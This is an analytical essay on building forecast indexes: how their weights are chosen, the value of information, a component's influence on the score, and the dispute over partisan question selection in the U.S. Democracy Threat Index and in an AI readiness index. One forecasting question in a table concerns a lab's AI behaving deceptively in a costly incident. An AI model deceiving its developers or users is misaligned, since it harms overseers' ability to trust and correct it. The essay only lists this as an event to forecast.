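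The largest difference is that an index places every possible future on one line from bad to good. Page and colleagues kept their scenarios separate because each called for different policies, for example on export controls or immigration. In the four-question index, a world with the audit law but none of the other favourable outcomes would score -20. So would a world with an incident list and full collaboration between the labs, but no audit law and at least one release without outside evaluation. A government would need to do quite different work in these two worlds, and it would have to go back to the separate questions to find out which one it was in.

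## How the weights should be chosen

An index author must decide how many points each question is worth. The participants at The Curve decided this with their ten-point vote. An author could instead weight all questions equally, or weight each question by how much its answer would change a forecast of some larger outcome, such as human extinction. The choice of weights can change the score as much as a change in the forecasts can. In the four-question example, equal weights lower the score from -28 to -37.5, although no probability has changed.

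### Weights from participants' judgement

Votes like the workshop's are an established way to weight composite indicators, which combine several measures into one number, such as the Human Development Index. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes a version in which experts divide, say, 100 tokens among the components, giving more to those they consider more important.

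Participants see all the questions and divide a fixed total of points among them, so they can allow for overlap. Someone who thinks outside scrutiny of AI developers deserves six points in all can split them between the audit law (A) and the release of models without outside evaluation (C). Raters who consider each question separately cannot do this.

Participants may not mean the same thing by their points. Metaculus describes weights as indicating how informative the questions are relative to one another. But a participant might give four points to the audit law because it would do the most good, because its chances are the most uncertain, or because it would show that governments take AI seriously. These reasons can conflict. A law that is almost certain to pass might do a great deal of good, but its passage would provide little new information. Once the organisers have added up the points,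 readers can't tell which reasons led to the totals.

No single voter has much power over the score. If 20 people had voted on the example index and one of them had moved all ten points from A to D, the weights of A and D would each have changed by 0.05 and the score would have gone from -28 to -30. Errors that many participants share are more serious. For instance, a topic in the news during the month of the vote may attract more points than it would a year later.

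### Equal weights

The case for equal weights comes mainly from research on prediction. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes called a linear model "proper" if researchers chose the weights that best predict a known outcome, such as graduate students' grades, and "improper" if they set the weights some other way, such as making them all equal. He presented evidence that even improper models predict better than experts' intuition, and he called equal weighting "quite robust".

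*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells one of Dawes's examples, a model of marriage with two equally weighted variables: how often a couple have sex and how often they argue. In one set of data, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, while 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. The sample was small, but later studies, also small, pointed the same way.

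Equal weights can predict about as well as carefully estimated ones because a regression fits chance patterns in its sample along with the real relationships, and the chance patterns don't recur in new cases. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes Daniel Kahneman's summary of the research, which is that an equally weighted formula is likely to be just as accurate on new cases as the regression that was optimal in the original sample. This holds only if each predictor has some validity and the researcher puts them all on comparable scales. A forecast index meets the second condition automatically, since every component is a probability. Whether it meets the first depends on how well the author has chosen the questions.

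Dawes's evidence applies only partly to readiness, because the studies had measurable outcomes to predict and readiness has none. The evidence can't show that equal weights would measure readiness accurately, but it does give a reason to doubt that fine distinctions between weights add much when the weights come from a small group's opinions. Dawes also discussed using equal weights to choose a bullet for the Denver police. That choice is closer to weighting an index, because it involves balancing several aims as well as making predictions.

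The table shows the example index recalculated with a weight of 0.25 for each question. The second column shows what the score would be if the index contained only that question.

| Question | Score on its own | Points with original weights | Points with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Audit law | -40 | -16 | -10 |
| B. Incident list | +20 | +6 | +5 |
| C. Release without outside evaluation | -50 | -10 | -12.5 |
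| D. All leading labs collaborate | -80 | -8 | -20 |
| **Score** | | **-28** | **-37.5** |

Most of the fall comes from D. It has the worst forecast of the four, and equal weighting raises its weight from 0.1 to 0.25. An author who thinks collaboration between every lab matters much less than an audit law will find this result misleading, and can fairly reply that equal weights are also a judgement about importance.

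Mistaking whether an event is good or bad news can distort an index more than misjudging the event's weight. If the author had wrongly counted a release without outside evaluation as good news, the original index would have stood at -8, an error of 20 points. Replacing every weight with 0.25 changes the score by only 9.5 points.

Metaculus already uses equal weights for its U.S. Democracy Threat Index. The index has 39 questions, so each has less than 3% of the weight and one poor question has little effect on the index. A poor question would matter more in an index of eight, where each would have 12.5% of the weight.

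### Value of information

Value of information is how much we expect learning the answer to one question to improve a forecast of another. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), one of the two influences on Metaculus's indexes, the Forecasting Research Institute used this measure to compare questions about AI. To use it, an author first picks an "ultimate question", the larger outcome that the smaller questions are meant to help predict.

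The study expresses the measure through Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, give an equivalent formula that is easier to follow:

VOI = H(p) - q · H(p₁) - (1 - q) · H(p₀)

Here p is the current probability of the ultimate outcome, and q is the probability that the smaller question resolves as Yes. The probability of the ultimate outcome becomes p₁ after a Yes and p₀ after a No. The entropy H(x) = -x log₂ x - (1 - x) log₂(1 - x) measures uncertainty. It is 0 when an outcome is certain and highest, at 1 bit, when the probability is 50%. Value of information is therefore the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the answer is known.

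A version based on squared error is simpler to calculate by hand. It replaces H(x) with x(1 - x), the expected Brier score of a well-calibrated forecast of x. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and a question about AI policy has a 20% chance of resolving as Yes. If a Yes would raise the risk to 30%, a No must lower it to 5%, because the average of the two risks, weighted by the chances of Yes and No, has to equal the present 10%.

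Before the question resolves, the expected squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090. After a Yes it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210, and after a No it is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A Yes would leave forecasters less certain than before, but a No is four times as likely. The average error after resolution is 0.2 × 0.210 + 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.080. The question is therefore worth 0.090 - 0.080 = 0.010, or about 11% of the 0.090 that a perfect forecast of extinction would be worth. Measured by entropy, it is worth 0.064 bits out of a possible 0.469, or about 14%.

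The two versions can also differ on which question is better. Suppose a second question has a 50% chance of Yes, and that a Yes would raise the risk to 20% while a No would eliminate it. Its squared-error value is also 0.010, but its entropy value is 0.108 bits, compared with 0.064 for the first question, because ruling something out completely counts for more under entropy. Dai and colleagues note that measures of informativeness can rank the same questions differently. An author who wants calculated weights therefore still has to choose a formula, and the choice affects the weights.

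### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each, between May 2022 and October 2023. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the team defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. The interviewee then named events, usually at three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this estimate substantially. These events formed a "conditional tree", a diagram in which each event makes the next ones and the final outcome more or less likely. The team offered $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to the most valuable questions.

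The team turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, who on average put the extinction risk at 0.25%, spent about a minute on each. The team then picked 11 questions, mostly high-ranking ones, for a second survey in which the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each. It later added two more. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

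The interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions for the same period (p = .025). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. For questions that resolve between 2040 and 2070, the interview questions were 11 times as informative, but the evidence for a real difference was weaker (p = .10).

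The platform questions were a weak comparison. They included whether a language model would beat a leading grandmaster at chess, which reveals almost nothing about extinction. The team acknowledges that platforms don't generally look for questions that are informative about something else. The selection process also differed, because the same eight superforecasters had helped screen the interview questions, while the team chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. The result therefore supports interviews followed by screening, and unscreened interview questions may have a smaller advantage.

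Even the informative questions removed little uncertainty. The study scores each question as a percentage of the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen. The best 2030 question scored 3.55%, and the seven interview questions that resolve by then averaged about 1.2%.

That best question asked whether AI systems would be preventing large numbers of people from using their money, voting or moving freely. It ranked first because of one superforecaster, for whom it scored 25%; its average score for the other seven was about 0.5%. That superforecaster gave the event only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Judging from the published averages, the ninefold advantage would shrink by about a third without that person's answer.

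Eleven experts who were much more worried, and whose estimates of extinction risk averaged 16.8%, answered random subsets of the same questions. The table shows a hypothetical index built from the six interview questions for 2030 that both groups rated, with each question weighted in proportion to its average value of information.

| Event by 2030 | Weight from superforecasters | Weight from experts |
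|---|---|---|
| AI systems deny many people access to money, voting or free movement | 45% | 29% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 21% | 15% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 17% | 4% |
| A leading lab's AI behaves deceptively in a costly incident | 12% | 20% |
| A US-China AI race, or very high investment with no dominant company | 3% | 9% |
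| AI systems make large-scale purchases on their own | Under 1% | 23% |

The question about autonomous purchasing would have almost no weight in one version of this index and the second-highest weight in the other. Removing the one extreme answer would cut the top weight in the superforecasters' column from 45% to about 10%. Only four or five experts rated each question, so some of the difference between the columns must come from who happened to answer. But people can also disagree for good reasons, because how informative a question is depends on what each person already believes. *Conditional Forecasting As Model Parameterization* recounts that the Forecasting Research Institute used such differences to compare people's views in another report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

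The ratings were also unstable. On the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' one-minute and 20-minute ratings was 0.03. Every superforecaster who quickly rated the question on deep learning revenue judged it worthless, but it came second in the slower survey. The surveys were two months apart, and the team reworded some questions in between. On the later questions the correlation was 0.99, but this probably reflects one extreme rating that barely changed, since the correlations for most of the individual questions were only 0.1 to 0.4.

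Workshop votes may be unstable too. The participants at The Curve had longer than a minute and could argue with one another, but they were also judging by impression. Nobody has repeated their vote, so we can't tell whether they would choose similar weights again.

The team recommends against treating its ratings as decisive, because the samples were small and forecasters find conditional forecasts difficult. Many initially gave contradictory answers, implying for example that extinction together with some earlier event was more likely than extinction overall. The study provides some evidence that careful interviews produce better questions, but its ratings aren't precise enough to use as weights.

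*CruxBench* measures changes in market prices instead of asking people how they would update. Dai and colleagues had eight language models each write one smaller question for each of 293 questions on the prediction market Polymarket. They recorded how far the market's probability moved when the smaller question's answer became known. The average movement was 0.016 bits for the best model's questions, compared with 0.007 for randomly chosen moments. When the researchers gave other models the answers to the best model's questions, those models' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. Value of information is therefore a useful measure, at least on average.

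An index author would need to measure this for a single question, which is much harder. A researcher can see how the market moved after a Yes but not how it would have moved after a No, and has no record of the probability the market gave to a Yes. Small differences in wording also matter a great deal. One of the Polymarket questions was whether anyone would return jewels stolen from the Louvre. One model's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The market moved by 0.135 bits on the arrests but by only 0.002 bits on the charges four days later. An author who calculated a weight for an "incident list" question would likewise have to recalculate it after any change to the resolution criteria.

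### Why these values do not work directly as weights

Even accurate values of information for every question would make poor weights, partly because they depend on how uncertain each answer is now. In the squared-error version, the value of information equals q(1 - q) multiplied by the square of p₁ - p₀, the gap between the risk after a Yes and the risk after a No. In the worked case this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.010. The forecast on the readiness index's question about sharing the benefits of AI is 0.5%. If q fell to that level and the gap stayed at 25 percentage points, the value would be about a thirtieth as large.

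A low value makes sense for deciding what to ask an oracle, but less sense as a weight, because a Yes would change the risk by just as much as before. Regularly recalculating the weights would also shrink a question's weight towards zero as its answer approached certainty. If a government passed the audit law, for example, the law would drop out of the index just as it began to protect people. If an author wants a linear score that follows the risk, and each answer affects the risk separately, the weight should be proportional to the gap alone.

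Values of information also can't simply be summed across questions. Suppose the worked case had a second question that was worded differently but always had the same answer as the first. Each question would be worth 0.010 by itself, but learning both answers would still be worth only 0.010, not 0.020, because the second answer adds no information. Using the separate values as weights would count the same fact twice.

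Equal weights have the same weakness. Adding a near-copy of the incident list question (B), also with a forecast of 60%, to the equally weighted example would raise the score from -37.5 to -26. The score would rise because the incident list would have 40% of the weight instead of 25%, even though the world would be no better prepared. An author who spots such a pair can drop one question or split a single question's weight between the two.

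Two questions can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose an audit law and a budget to enforce it each have an independent 50% chance, and the extinction risk is 2.5% if both exist and 12.5% otherwise. The overall risk is again 10%. Learning about either one alone is worth 0.000625, so the separate values add up to 0.00125. Learning about both is worth 0.001875, which is 50% more, because the law reduces the risk only if the budget exists too. A linear index can't represent this dependence with any set of weights.

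The accurate solution is to ask forecasters about every combination of answers, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from 16 for four questions to 256 for eight. McCaslin and colleagues tried it with four questions, and seven of the eight superforecasters responded. On average, their estimate of extinction risk would become 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did.

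Finally, all these calculations need an ultimate question. McCaslin and colleagues could use extinction because forecasters can assign a probability to it. Metaculus created indexes partly so that authors would not have to define their ultimate question strictly. If an author uses extinction to calculate the weights, the index no longer measures readiness, and people who worry more about unemployment or the concentration of power would need different weights.

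### Stated weight and real influence

Paruolo and colleagues show that a component with twice the weight of another often doesn't have twice the influence on an index's result, although readers naturally assume it does. They define a component's influence as the average percentage by which the variance of the overall score would shrink if that component were fixed at some value.

Their first example is a university dean who rates staff on research, teaching and administrative work, with a third of the weight on each. If the three ratings are unrelated but research ratings have seven times the variance of the others, research has an influence of 78% and teaching and administration less than 2% each. The dean can correct this by rescaling the ratings so that they vary equally. But if teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7, and research is unrelated to either, teaching and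 administration have an influence of 66% each and research only 23%. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts nearly three times as much as research, even though their weights are equal.

A measure's stated weight can differ widely from its influence on an index. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the stated weights ranged from 11% for school enrolment to 33% each for income and life expectancy. But countries that did well on one measure usually did well on the others, so all four measures had an influence of around 80%. Paruolo and colleagues describe the weights in such cases as "little more than cosmetic". Negative correlations had the opposite effect in the Sustainable Society Index, where two components each had a weight of two-sevenths but their influences were 67% and 9%.

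These indicators compare many countries, but the readiness index covers a single world, so the closest equivalent to the differences between countries is the spread of possible final scores. The table shows the same measure of influence for the four-question example, first with independent answers and then with the dependent answers described earlier, where favourable answers always arrive in the order B, A, C, D.

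| Question | Stated weight | Influence if independent | Influence if dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Audit law | 40% | 53% | 87% |
| B. Incident list | 30% | 34% | 60% |
| C. Release without outside evaluation | 20% | 12% | 78% |
| D. All leading labs collaborate | 10% | 1% | 32% |

If the answers are independent, D has 10% of the weight but only about 1% of the influence, because forecasters are already fairly sure the answer will be No. If they are dependent, C has more influence than B despite its lower weight. In that scenario, outside evaluation of every model happens only when the list and the law also exist, so a favourable answer on C guarantees a final score of at least 80. The percentages in the last column add up to more than 100% because learning one answer also changes the forecasts for the others.

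One percentage point on A always moves the score four times as far as one on D, so the stated weights still have an exact meaning. But readers can't tell from the weights alone which questions will decide where the index ends up, because that also depends on the probabilities and on how the answers are related.

An author might try to choose weights that give each component its intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues tried this for five indicators and found that four would have needed at least one negative weight, so that doing better on some component would lower the overall score. A forecast index would also need new weights whenever the forecasts changed. It is more practical to keep the weights fixed and publish an analysis of each component's influence beside them. Paruolo and colleagues consider statistical analysis essential to stop the media and others from taking such numbers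 at face value, and they cite the recommendations on it in the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008).

### When the weights matter little

Because the index is a weighted average of the scores that each question would have on its own, it always lies between the lowest and highest of those scores. In the example these are -80 for D and +20 for B, so the choice of weights can change the index substantially. If every question scored between -35 and -25, the index would stay in that range whatever the weights.

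Even when the spread is wide, replacing equal weights with unequal ones changes the score only if the questions that gain weight have better or worse forecasts, on average, than those that lose it. In the example, the original weights favour A and B, which have better forecasts than C and D, so the original score is higher than the score with equal weights. If the larger weights had gone to one question with a good forecast and one with a bad forecast, the effects could have largely cancelled out.

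Authors can test this. Athanassoglou (2013), who warns that comparisons between composite scores sometimes depend critically on the weights, treats the weights as imprecise and looks for rankings that hold up anyway. The same approach works for a single score. In the example, authors could keep 80% of the original weighting and let a critic distribute the remaining 20% in any way. The critic could lower the score to -38.4 by giving all of the 20% to D, or raise it to -18.4 by giving it all to B. The index stays clearly negative, so small disagreements about weights change its exact value but not its sign. A reader should therefore not make much of the difference between -28 and -33.

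Weights can also determine whether the score rises or falls. If forecasters became more optimistic about every question, the score would rise with any set of positive weights. But suppose they raised their forecast for the audit law from 30% to 40% and lowered their forecast for the incident list from 60% to 50%. The original weights would add two points to the score, equal weights would leave it unchanged, and swapping the weights of these two questions would subtract two points. In such a case, reporting the two changes separately is more useful than debating the total.

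Equal weights are a sensible starting point for an index of eight questions chosen at a workshop. They are easy to explain, and neither a short vote nor existing measurements of value of information are reliable enough to justify small differences in weight. An author who uses unequal weights should be able to give a reason, such as an overlap between two questions or a large difference in how many people two outcomes would protect. Value of information is more useful earlier, when it can help the author discard questions whose answers would change nobody's mind.

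Equal weights also allow a rough calculation for the real readiness index. If the four questions with known forecasts all belong to the index and those forecasts still hold, together they subtract about 28 points. The chance of a favourable answer on the other four questions would then have to average about 78% for the score to reach zero.

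## How the choice of questions shapes the answer

Changing an index's weights only changes how much each existing question counts. Some critics think the choice of questions matters far more, because whoever picks them largely determines the result, even if the forecasts are honest. For example, an author who mainly asks about the faults of one government will get an alarming score while that government is in office. The best-documented dispute of this kind is about the U.S. Democracy Threat Index.

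### How the democracy index works

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists from Dartmouth College and other institutions that has monitored democratic norms since 2017, chose the index's 39 questions. According to Metaculus, they cover electoral integrity, political rights, civil liberties, the rule of law, institutional checks and balances, and the integrity of information. Each question is about whether a specific event will happen within a two-year period. Yes is always the bad outcome, so the index is the average probability of a Yes.

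Forecasters can enter probabilities for 2025–26 and 2027–28. The organisers filled in ("backfilled") the answers for 2021–22 and 2023–24 afterwards to give forecasters base rates. Since a resolved question counts as either 0% or 100%, the value for a past period is the share of the listed events that happened.

Each question stands for a broader principle. Bright Line Watch's list has three questions for the principle that all adult citizens enjoy the same legal and political rights. They cover whether the authorities will refuse to recognise the citizenship of US-born children of non-citizens, transfer citizens to prisons abroad, or try to revoke naturalised citizens' citizenship over their later conduct. All three were controversial in 2025. The principle would have applied equally well ten years earlier, but someone writing the questions then would probably have chosen different events.

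Not every source counts 39 questions. Metaculus's list of 40 probably includes the separate question on experts' ratings of American democracy. Scott Alexander counts 153 on Astral Codex Ten. He probably counted each question once for each of the four periods, which would give 156, and left out a few that don't apply. For instance, a question about losing presidential candidates has no answer for 2021–22 or 2025–26. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) counts 37 events for 2025–26, probably because it leaves out the presidential question and another that Metaculus annulled.

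### The charge of partisan selection

A commenter called Larks made the bluntest objection, under the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. Larks described Bright Line Watch as "basically a group of left-wing academics" who had listed things they thought the current administration might do and called them threats to democracy. Larks said the group had left out any question that might make that administration look good or the previous one look bad.

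The backfilled answers contradict the last part of this charge. The table shows seven of the questions. Its results come from those Metaculus displays with *Will the Department of Justice indict a high-profile individual*, *Will an active duty U.S. senior military leader join an election campaign* and *Will at least 10 individuals affiliated with the U.S. president* (2025), and from Bright Line Watch's later count. Joe Biden was president for almost all of the first two periods.

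| Event | 2021–22 | 2023–24 | 2025–26, by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department indicts a high-profile opponent of the president | No | Yes | Open |
| Justice Department declines to act on a contempt referral for an official who served under the president | No | Yes | Open |
| Ten or more of the president's affiliates receive pardons or commutations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Justice Department overrides normal procedures to pursue an opponent | No | No | Yes |
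| Justice Department overrides normal procedures to protect the president, family or allies | No | No | Yes |
| White House directs agencies to target three or more critics | No | No | Yes |
| A federal court holds part of the executive branch in contempt | No | No | Yes |

Three of these events count against the Biden administration, so the list is less one-sided than Larks suggests. But the table also shows how much the answers depend on wording. The Yes for an indictment in 2023–24 presumably refers to the federal cases against Donald Trump. Those cases did not produce a Yes on the similar question in Metaculus' *Will senior DOJ leaders override normal procedures* (2025), because of the phrase "override normal procedures". A defender of the index would say this phrase separates ordinary prosecution from abuse of power, while a critic would say it is a way to excuse one party's prosecutions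 and condemn the other's. Forecasters can't settle that dispute, because they have to answer the question as worded.

Larks also disputed the organisers' answer of No for the Biden years on whether the Justice Department would override normal procedures to protect the president's family. Larks argued that the plea deal the department offered Biden's son Hunter should have made the answer Yes. Larks also complained that on one chart the bar for a 100% result under Biden was shorter than the bar for a 40% forecast under Trump.

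Metaculus replied that the chart looked as it did because the site draws resolved Yes and No bars at the same height. It promised to revisit the label "nonpartisan", but defended Bright Line Watch's record. During Trump's first term, the group's experts had rated American democracy less harshly than the public did, and their ratings had stayed fairly stable. Its reports had also harshly criticised Biden and figures on the left, and outlets such as Fox and the *Daily Mail* had cited its research. This record gives reasons to trust the group's ratings, but doesn't show that the group chose its questions even-handedly. Metaculus did not respond to the example of Hunter Biden.

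The index's stated purpose partly supports Larks. According to Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag*, the researchers designed it to track areas of concern during Trump's presidency and say it could also be used for future presidencies. This aim is reasonable for a monitoring project, but it makes the index a poor tool for comparing Trump with other presidents.

The choice of questions can affect the index much more than one disputed resolution. With 39 equally weighted questions, changing one answer from No to Yes adds about 2.6 points to the index for a past period. Suppose a critic adds ten questions when the index is at 39%, its value for 2027–28 when Alexander wrote. The index falls to 33% if forecasters give each new event a 10% chance, and rises to 47% if they give each an 80% chance. The critic could justify either set of questions as relevant to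 democracy, and every forecast could be well calibrated.

### Bribes and cryptocurrency

Alexander is more sympathetic to the index but sees the same weakness. Two of its questions ask whether a company will receive a large benefit from the government after spending $1 million on "a group or cryptocurrency linked to the president". Alexander points out that buying an official's cryptocurrency has so far been a distinctively Republican form of corruption. Leaving it out would have biased the questions towards finding corruption among Democrats, but including it raises the suspicion that the organisers searched harder for Republican methods than for Democratic ones, which they cannot disprove.

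Keeping only the most obvious threats, such as cancelled elections, would not solve the problem. Alexander suggests that one party might be more likely to cancel elections and the other to censor speech, and someone would still have to decide whether the two are equally serious.

The cryptocurrency wording has made no difference so far. The question about benefits from a cabinet agency resolved as Yes because the Department of Homeland Security awarded the GEO Group a no-bid contract worth over $100 million after $1 million in donations to MAGA Inc., a political fundraising group linked to Trump. Metaculus annulled the other question, about mergers, because it misstated the roles of two government agencies and depended on information that isn't public. To show that a suspicious phrase has biased an index's score, a critic therefore has to check whether the phrase changed any answers.

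### Why the backfilled past is misleading

The index's backfilled periods make recent years look worse by comparison. Alexander thinks this comparison shows very little, because the organisers wrote the questions in 2025. They may have found new threats more exciting to ask about than things that had already happened, which would lower the values for earlier years even if democracy was no healthier then.

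To see how large this effect could be, suppose that each of 100 possible threats to democracy always has a 20% chance of happening in any two-year period. Twenty of them happen in the current period. An author who follows the news lists all 20, along with 20 of the 80 that do not happen, so the index for the current period is 50%. If events in different periods are independent, the same list would score about 20% for any earlier period. A reader comparing the two scores would wrongly conclude that democracy had declined sharply.

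In this example the same list should also fall back to about 20% in the next period. Forecasts for 2027–28 therefore give some indication of whether the organisers merely picked events that happened to be in the news. Bright Line Watch reports that in August 2026, forecasters gave eight of the 11 events that had already happened in 2025–26 at least a 75% chance of happening again in 2027–28, so they evidently don't regard those eight as flukes. But Trump's term runs until January 2029, so we can't tell from their forecasts whether the list measures threats to democracy in general or the habits of one administration.

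Alexander considers the values for 2025–26 and 2027–28 "pretty believable", because both come from forecasts on the same questions. Forecasters seemed to expect no further decline by the end of Trump's term, which Alexander found reassuring. Even this comparison is flawed, because the questions opened in September 2025, a third of the way through the first period, and four had resolved as Yes before the index formally launched as a prize competition on 11 December. The 2027–28 period is the only one for which the organisers chose every question without knowing any of the answers.

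Backfilled answers can still be useful as base rates. In the invented example, the 20% from earlier periods is the correct forecast for the next one, while the 50% from the current period is far too high. But if the organisers also avoided events that had happened before, the rate from earlier periods would be lower than the true rate.

Alexander expects the index to become more valuable as it ages, provided the questions stay the same, because its biases are those of 2025. By 2035 Democrats may have taken up cryptocurrency schemes, or Republicans may have dropped them, and nobody will have been able to adapt the list to the change. This is a good argument for leaving a list alone, but age doesn't guarantee neutrality. A list that treats both parties fairly today could become unfair if one of them changed its methods, and a fixed list will miss kinds of threat that emerge after it was written.

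Keeping the questions fixed is also hard. Besides annulling the merger question, Metaculus mistakenly resolved as Yes a question about deploying the military in three or more large cities, then annulled it and reopened it in July 2026. Alexander wants a policy on whether and how Metaculus will add questions. That policy would also need to cover replacements.

### Experts, the crowd and AI forecasters

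An index separates choosing the questions from forecasting the answers, and Bright Line Watch's surveys show why this is worthwhile. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Andrew Little checked political scientists' forecasts in these surveys of 69 events that would be bad for democracy. On average, the experts gave these events a 45% chance, but only 22% happened. The experts with the lowest opinion of American democracy were the most pessimistic, and their forecasts were only slightly better than answering 50% every time.

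Combining forecasts and correcting for pessimism halved the average squared error, from 0.20 for individual experts' forecasts to 0.10 for the adjusted group medians. The second figure may be too low, because Little appears to have fitted the correction to the same events used to test it. Better forecasting also cannot correct a biased list of questions. If pessimistic experts also think of more alarming questions, which Little did not test, the index would keep that bias even if every forecast were perfect.

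In July 2026, Bright Line Watch asked 568 experts about six of the index's questions, adjusted their answers for past pessimism, and compared them with forecasts from the Metaculus crowd and three AI forecasters, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. All the forecasts gave only a 4–11% chance that the president would suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court, in 2027–28. They also roughly agreed on the chance of a Justice Department investigation or prosecution of a high-profile opponent (46–61%).

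The experts, the crowd and the AI forecasters disagreed more on two other questions. The experts gave a 14% chance, the crowd 17% and the AI forecasters 26–42% that two or more losing candidates for governor or the Senate would refuse to concede in 2026. The crowd gave a 45% chance that an official would direct law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027–28, while the other two groups gave 11–24%.

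Across all 38 open questions for 2027–28, the crowd's forecasts and the median AI forecasts had a correlation of 0.88, but their averages differed. An index calculated from FutureSearch's forecasts would be 42%, compared with 34% from Mantic's and 31% from Preseen's. Changing the forecaster could therefore move the index by about as much as adding ten questions could. Once the outcomes are known, readers will be able to tell which forecaster was most accurate, but not which questions belonged on the list.

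For 2025–26 the correlation was only 0.30, mainly because forecasters disagreed about whether past events met the resolution criteria. The crowd gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign within the period. Preseen and FutureSearch pointed out that one already had: Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, filed in January to run for Congress, less than six months after leaving active duty. The crowd also gave only a 13% chance on the question about a benefit from a cabinet agency before FutureSearch drew attention to the GEO Group contract. Correcting those two forecasts to 100% adds nearly five percentage points to an average across 37 questions.

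The AI forecasters sometimes misread the criteria. Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state would lose its law against lawsuits intended to silence critics, while the crowd gave 3%. Bright Line Watch judged the evidence too weak to resolve the question. Even with detailed criteria, an index still depends on judgement, and its score can be wrong because nobody has noticed that an event took place.

The experts' overall rating of American democracy is a different kind of check because it doesn't depend on a list of events. Metaculus forecasters expected a rating of 50 out of 100 at the end of 2025, and Mantic expected 52. According to Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026), the experts gave 60 just before the American raid that captured Venezuela's president on 3 January, and 56 just after it. The crowd's error is weak evidence about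 the index, because this fortieth question is separate from it. Metaculus' *How will Bright Line Watch experts rate US democracy* (2025) also had only four forecasters soon after it opened.

The direction of change is more informative than the level. The experts' rating rose from 54 in September 2025 to 60 in July 2026, and the index's forecast for 2027–28 fell from a peak of 47% to 39%, which is also an improvement. This agreement makes it less likely that the improvement came only from the choice of questions, but it can't show whether 39% is the right level.

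### An AI index from one workshop

The participants at The Curve were asking about a date five years away, so they couldn't choose events they already knew had happened. The readiness index therefore avoids the worst problem with backfilling, but calculating scores for earlier years would introduce it. If most of the questions are about laws and institutions that people want but don't yet have, earlier years will score badly almost by definition, and existing safeguards that later disappear won't count at all.

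In other respects the readiness index is more sensitive to the choice of questions. If a Yes on either question is good news, replacing one forecast at 11% with one forecast at 80% would raise an equally weighted index of eight questions by about 17 points on a scale from -100 to 100. The same replacement would raise an index of 39 questions by 3.5 points. Bright Line Watch also started from principles that apply to any government. The workshop's participants had no such list, and people who attend an AI conference and want to discuss AGI arriving in 2030 probably share some assumptions. A vote reinforces these assumptions, because a worry that only two or three participants share is unlikely to collect enough points.

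The participants also chose how demanding each question would be. In the four-question example, question C is whether any frontier model will lack an outside evaluation, and question D is whether all the leading labs will collaborate. Suppose the questions had instead been whether most frontier models will lack an outside evaluation and whether at least half the leading labs will collaborate. If forecasters gave these a 40% and a 60% chance, the score would be -4 instead of -28, with no change in the subjects, the weights or the world.

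Critics may disagree about which answer to a question counts as progress, and more accurate forecasts would not narrow that disagreement. The dispute over AI readiness is more about regulation than about parties. Someone who believes that an audit law would burden small developers without making AI safer might count a Yes on A as a setback. Reversing A's direction would raise the example's score from -28 to +4.

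Metaculus could measure how much the selection of questions matters. Each workshop participant had to choose three questions, so there were probably more suggestions than the eight chosen for the index. Metaculus could publish the rejected questions, open them to forecasters, and calculate the score for many sets of eight from the whole pool. If nearly all the sets scored about the same, the vote had little effect. A better test would use a second list from people who disagree with the first group about regulation, and let them set the directions too.

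## Why the score moves and when a movement is informative

When Metaculus launched the readiness index, it said a rise in the score means forecasters as a whole think 2030 is looking better than they previously expected. That is right if the same people have revised their forecasts on the same questions, but the score can also change because Metaculus adds a question, new people start forecasting, or a deadline gets closer. The index page shows how much the score has changed in the past week, so readers will often see small changes and wonder what caused them.

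### How far one forecast moves the score

If only one forecast changes, the score changes by 200 × w × s × Δp, where Δp is the change in probability. The 200 is the 100 in the formula multiplied by the 2 in 2p − 1. In the four-question example, the audit law (A) has a weight of 0.4, so a rise from 30% to 50% adds 200 × 0.4 × 0.20 = 16 points and takes the score from -28 to -12. The same rise in the forecast for collaboration between all the labs (D) would add only 4 points.

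A given percentage-point rise in a question's forecast adds the same amount to the score wherever it starts. A rise from 1% to 6% therefore adds as much as a rise from 50% to 55%, although the first makes the event six times as likely. As a result, the index barely moves in response to early progress on unlikely events. If the forecast for a mechanism to share the benefits of AI doubled from 0.5% to 1%, and the question had an eighth of the weight, the score would rise by about a tenth of a point.

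A single piece of news often affects several questions. For example, a serious AI accident might lead Congress to take up an audit bill and frighten the labs into testing and cooperating more.

| Question | Change in forecast | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Audit law | 30% to 50% | +16 |
| B. Incident list | 60% to 70% | +6 |
| C. Release without outside evaluation | 75% to 60% | +6 |
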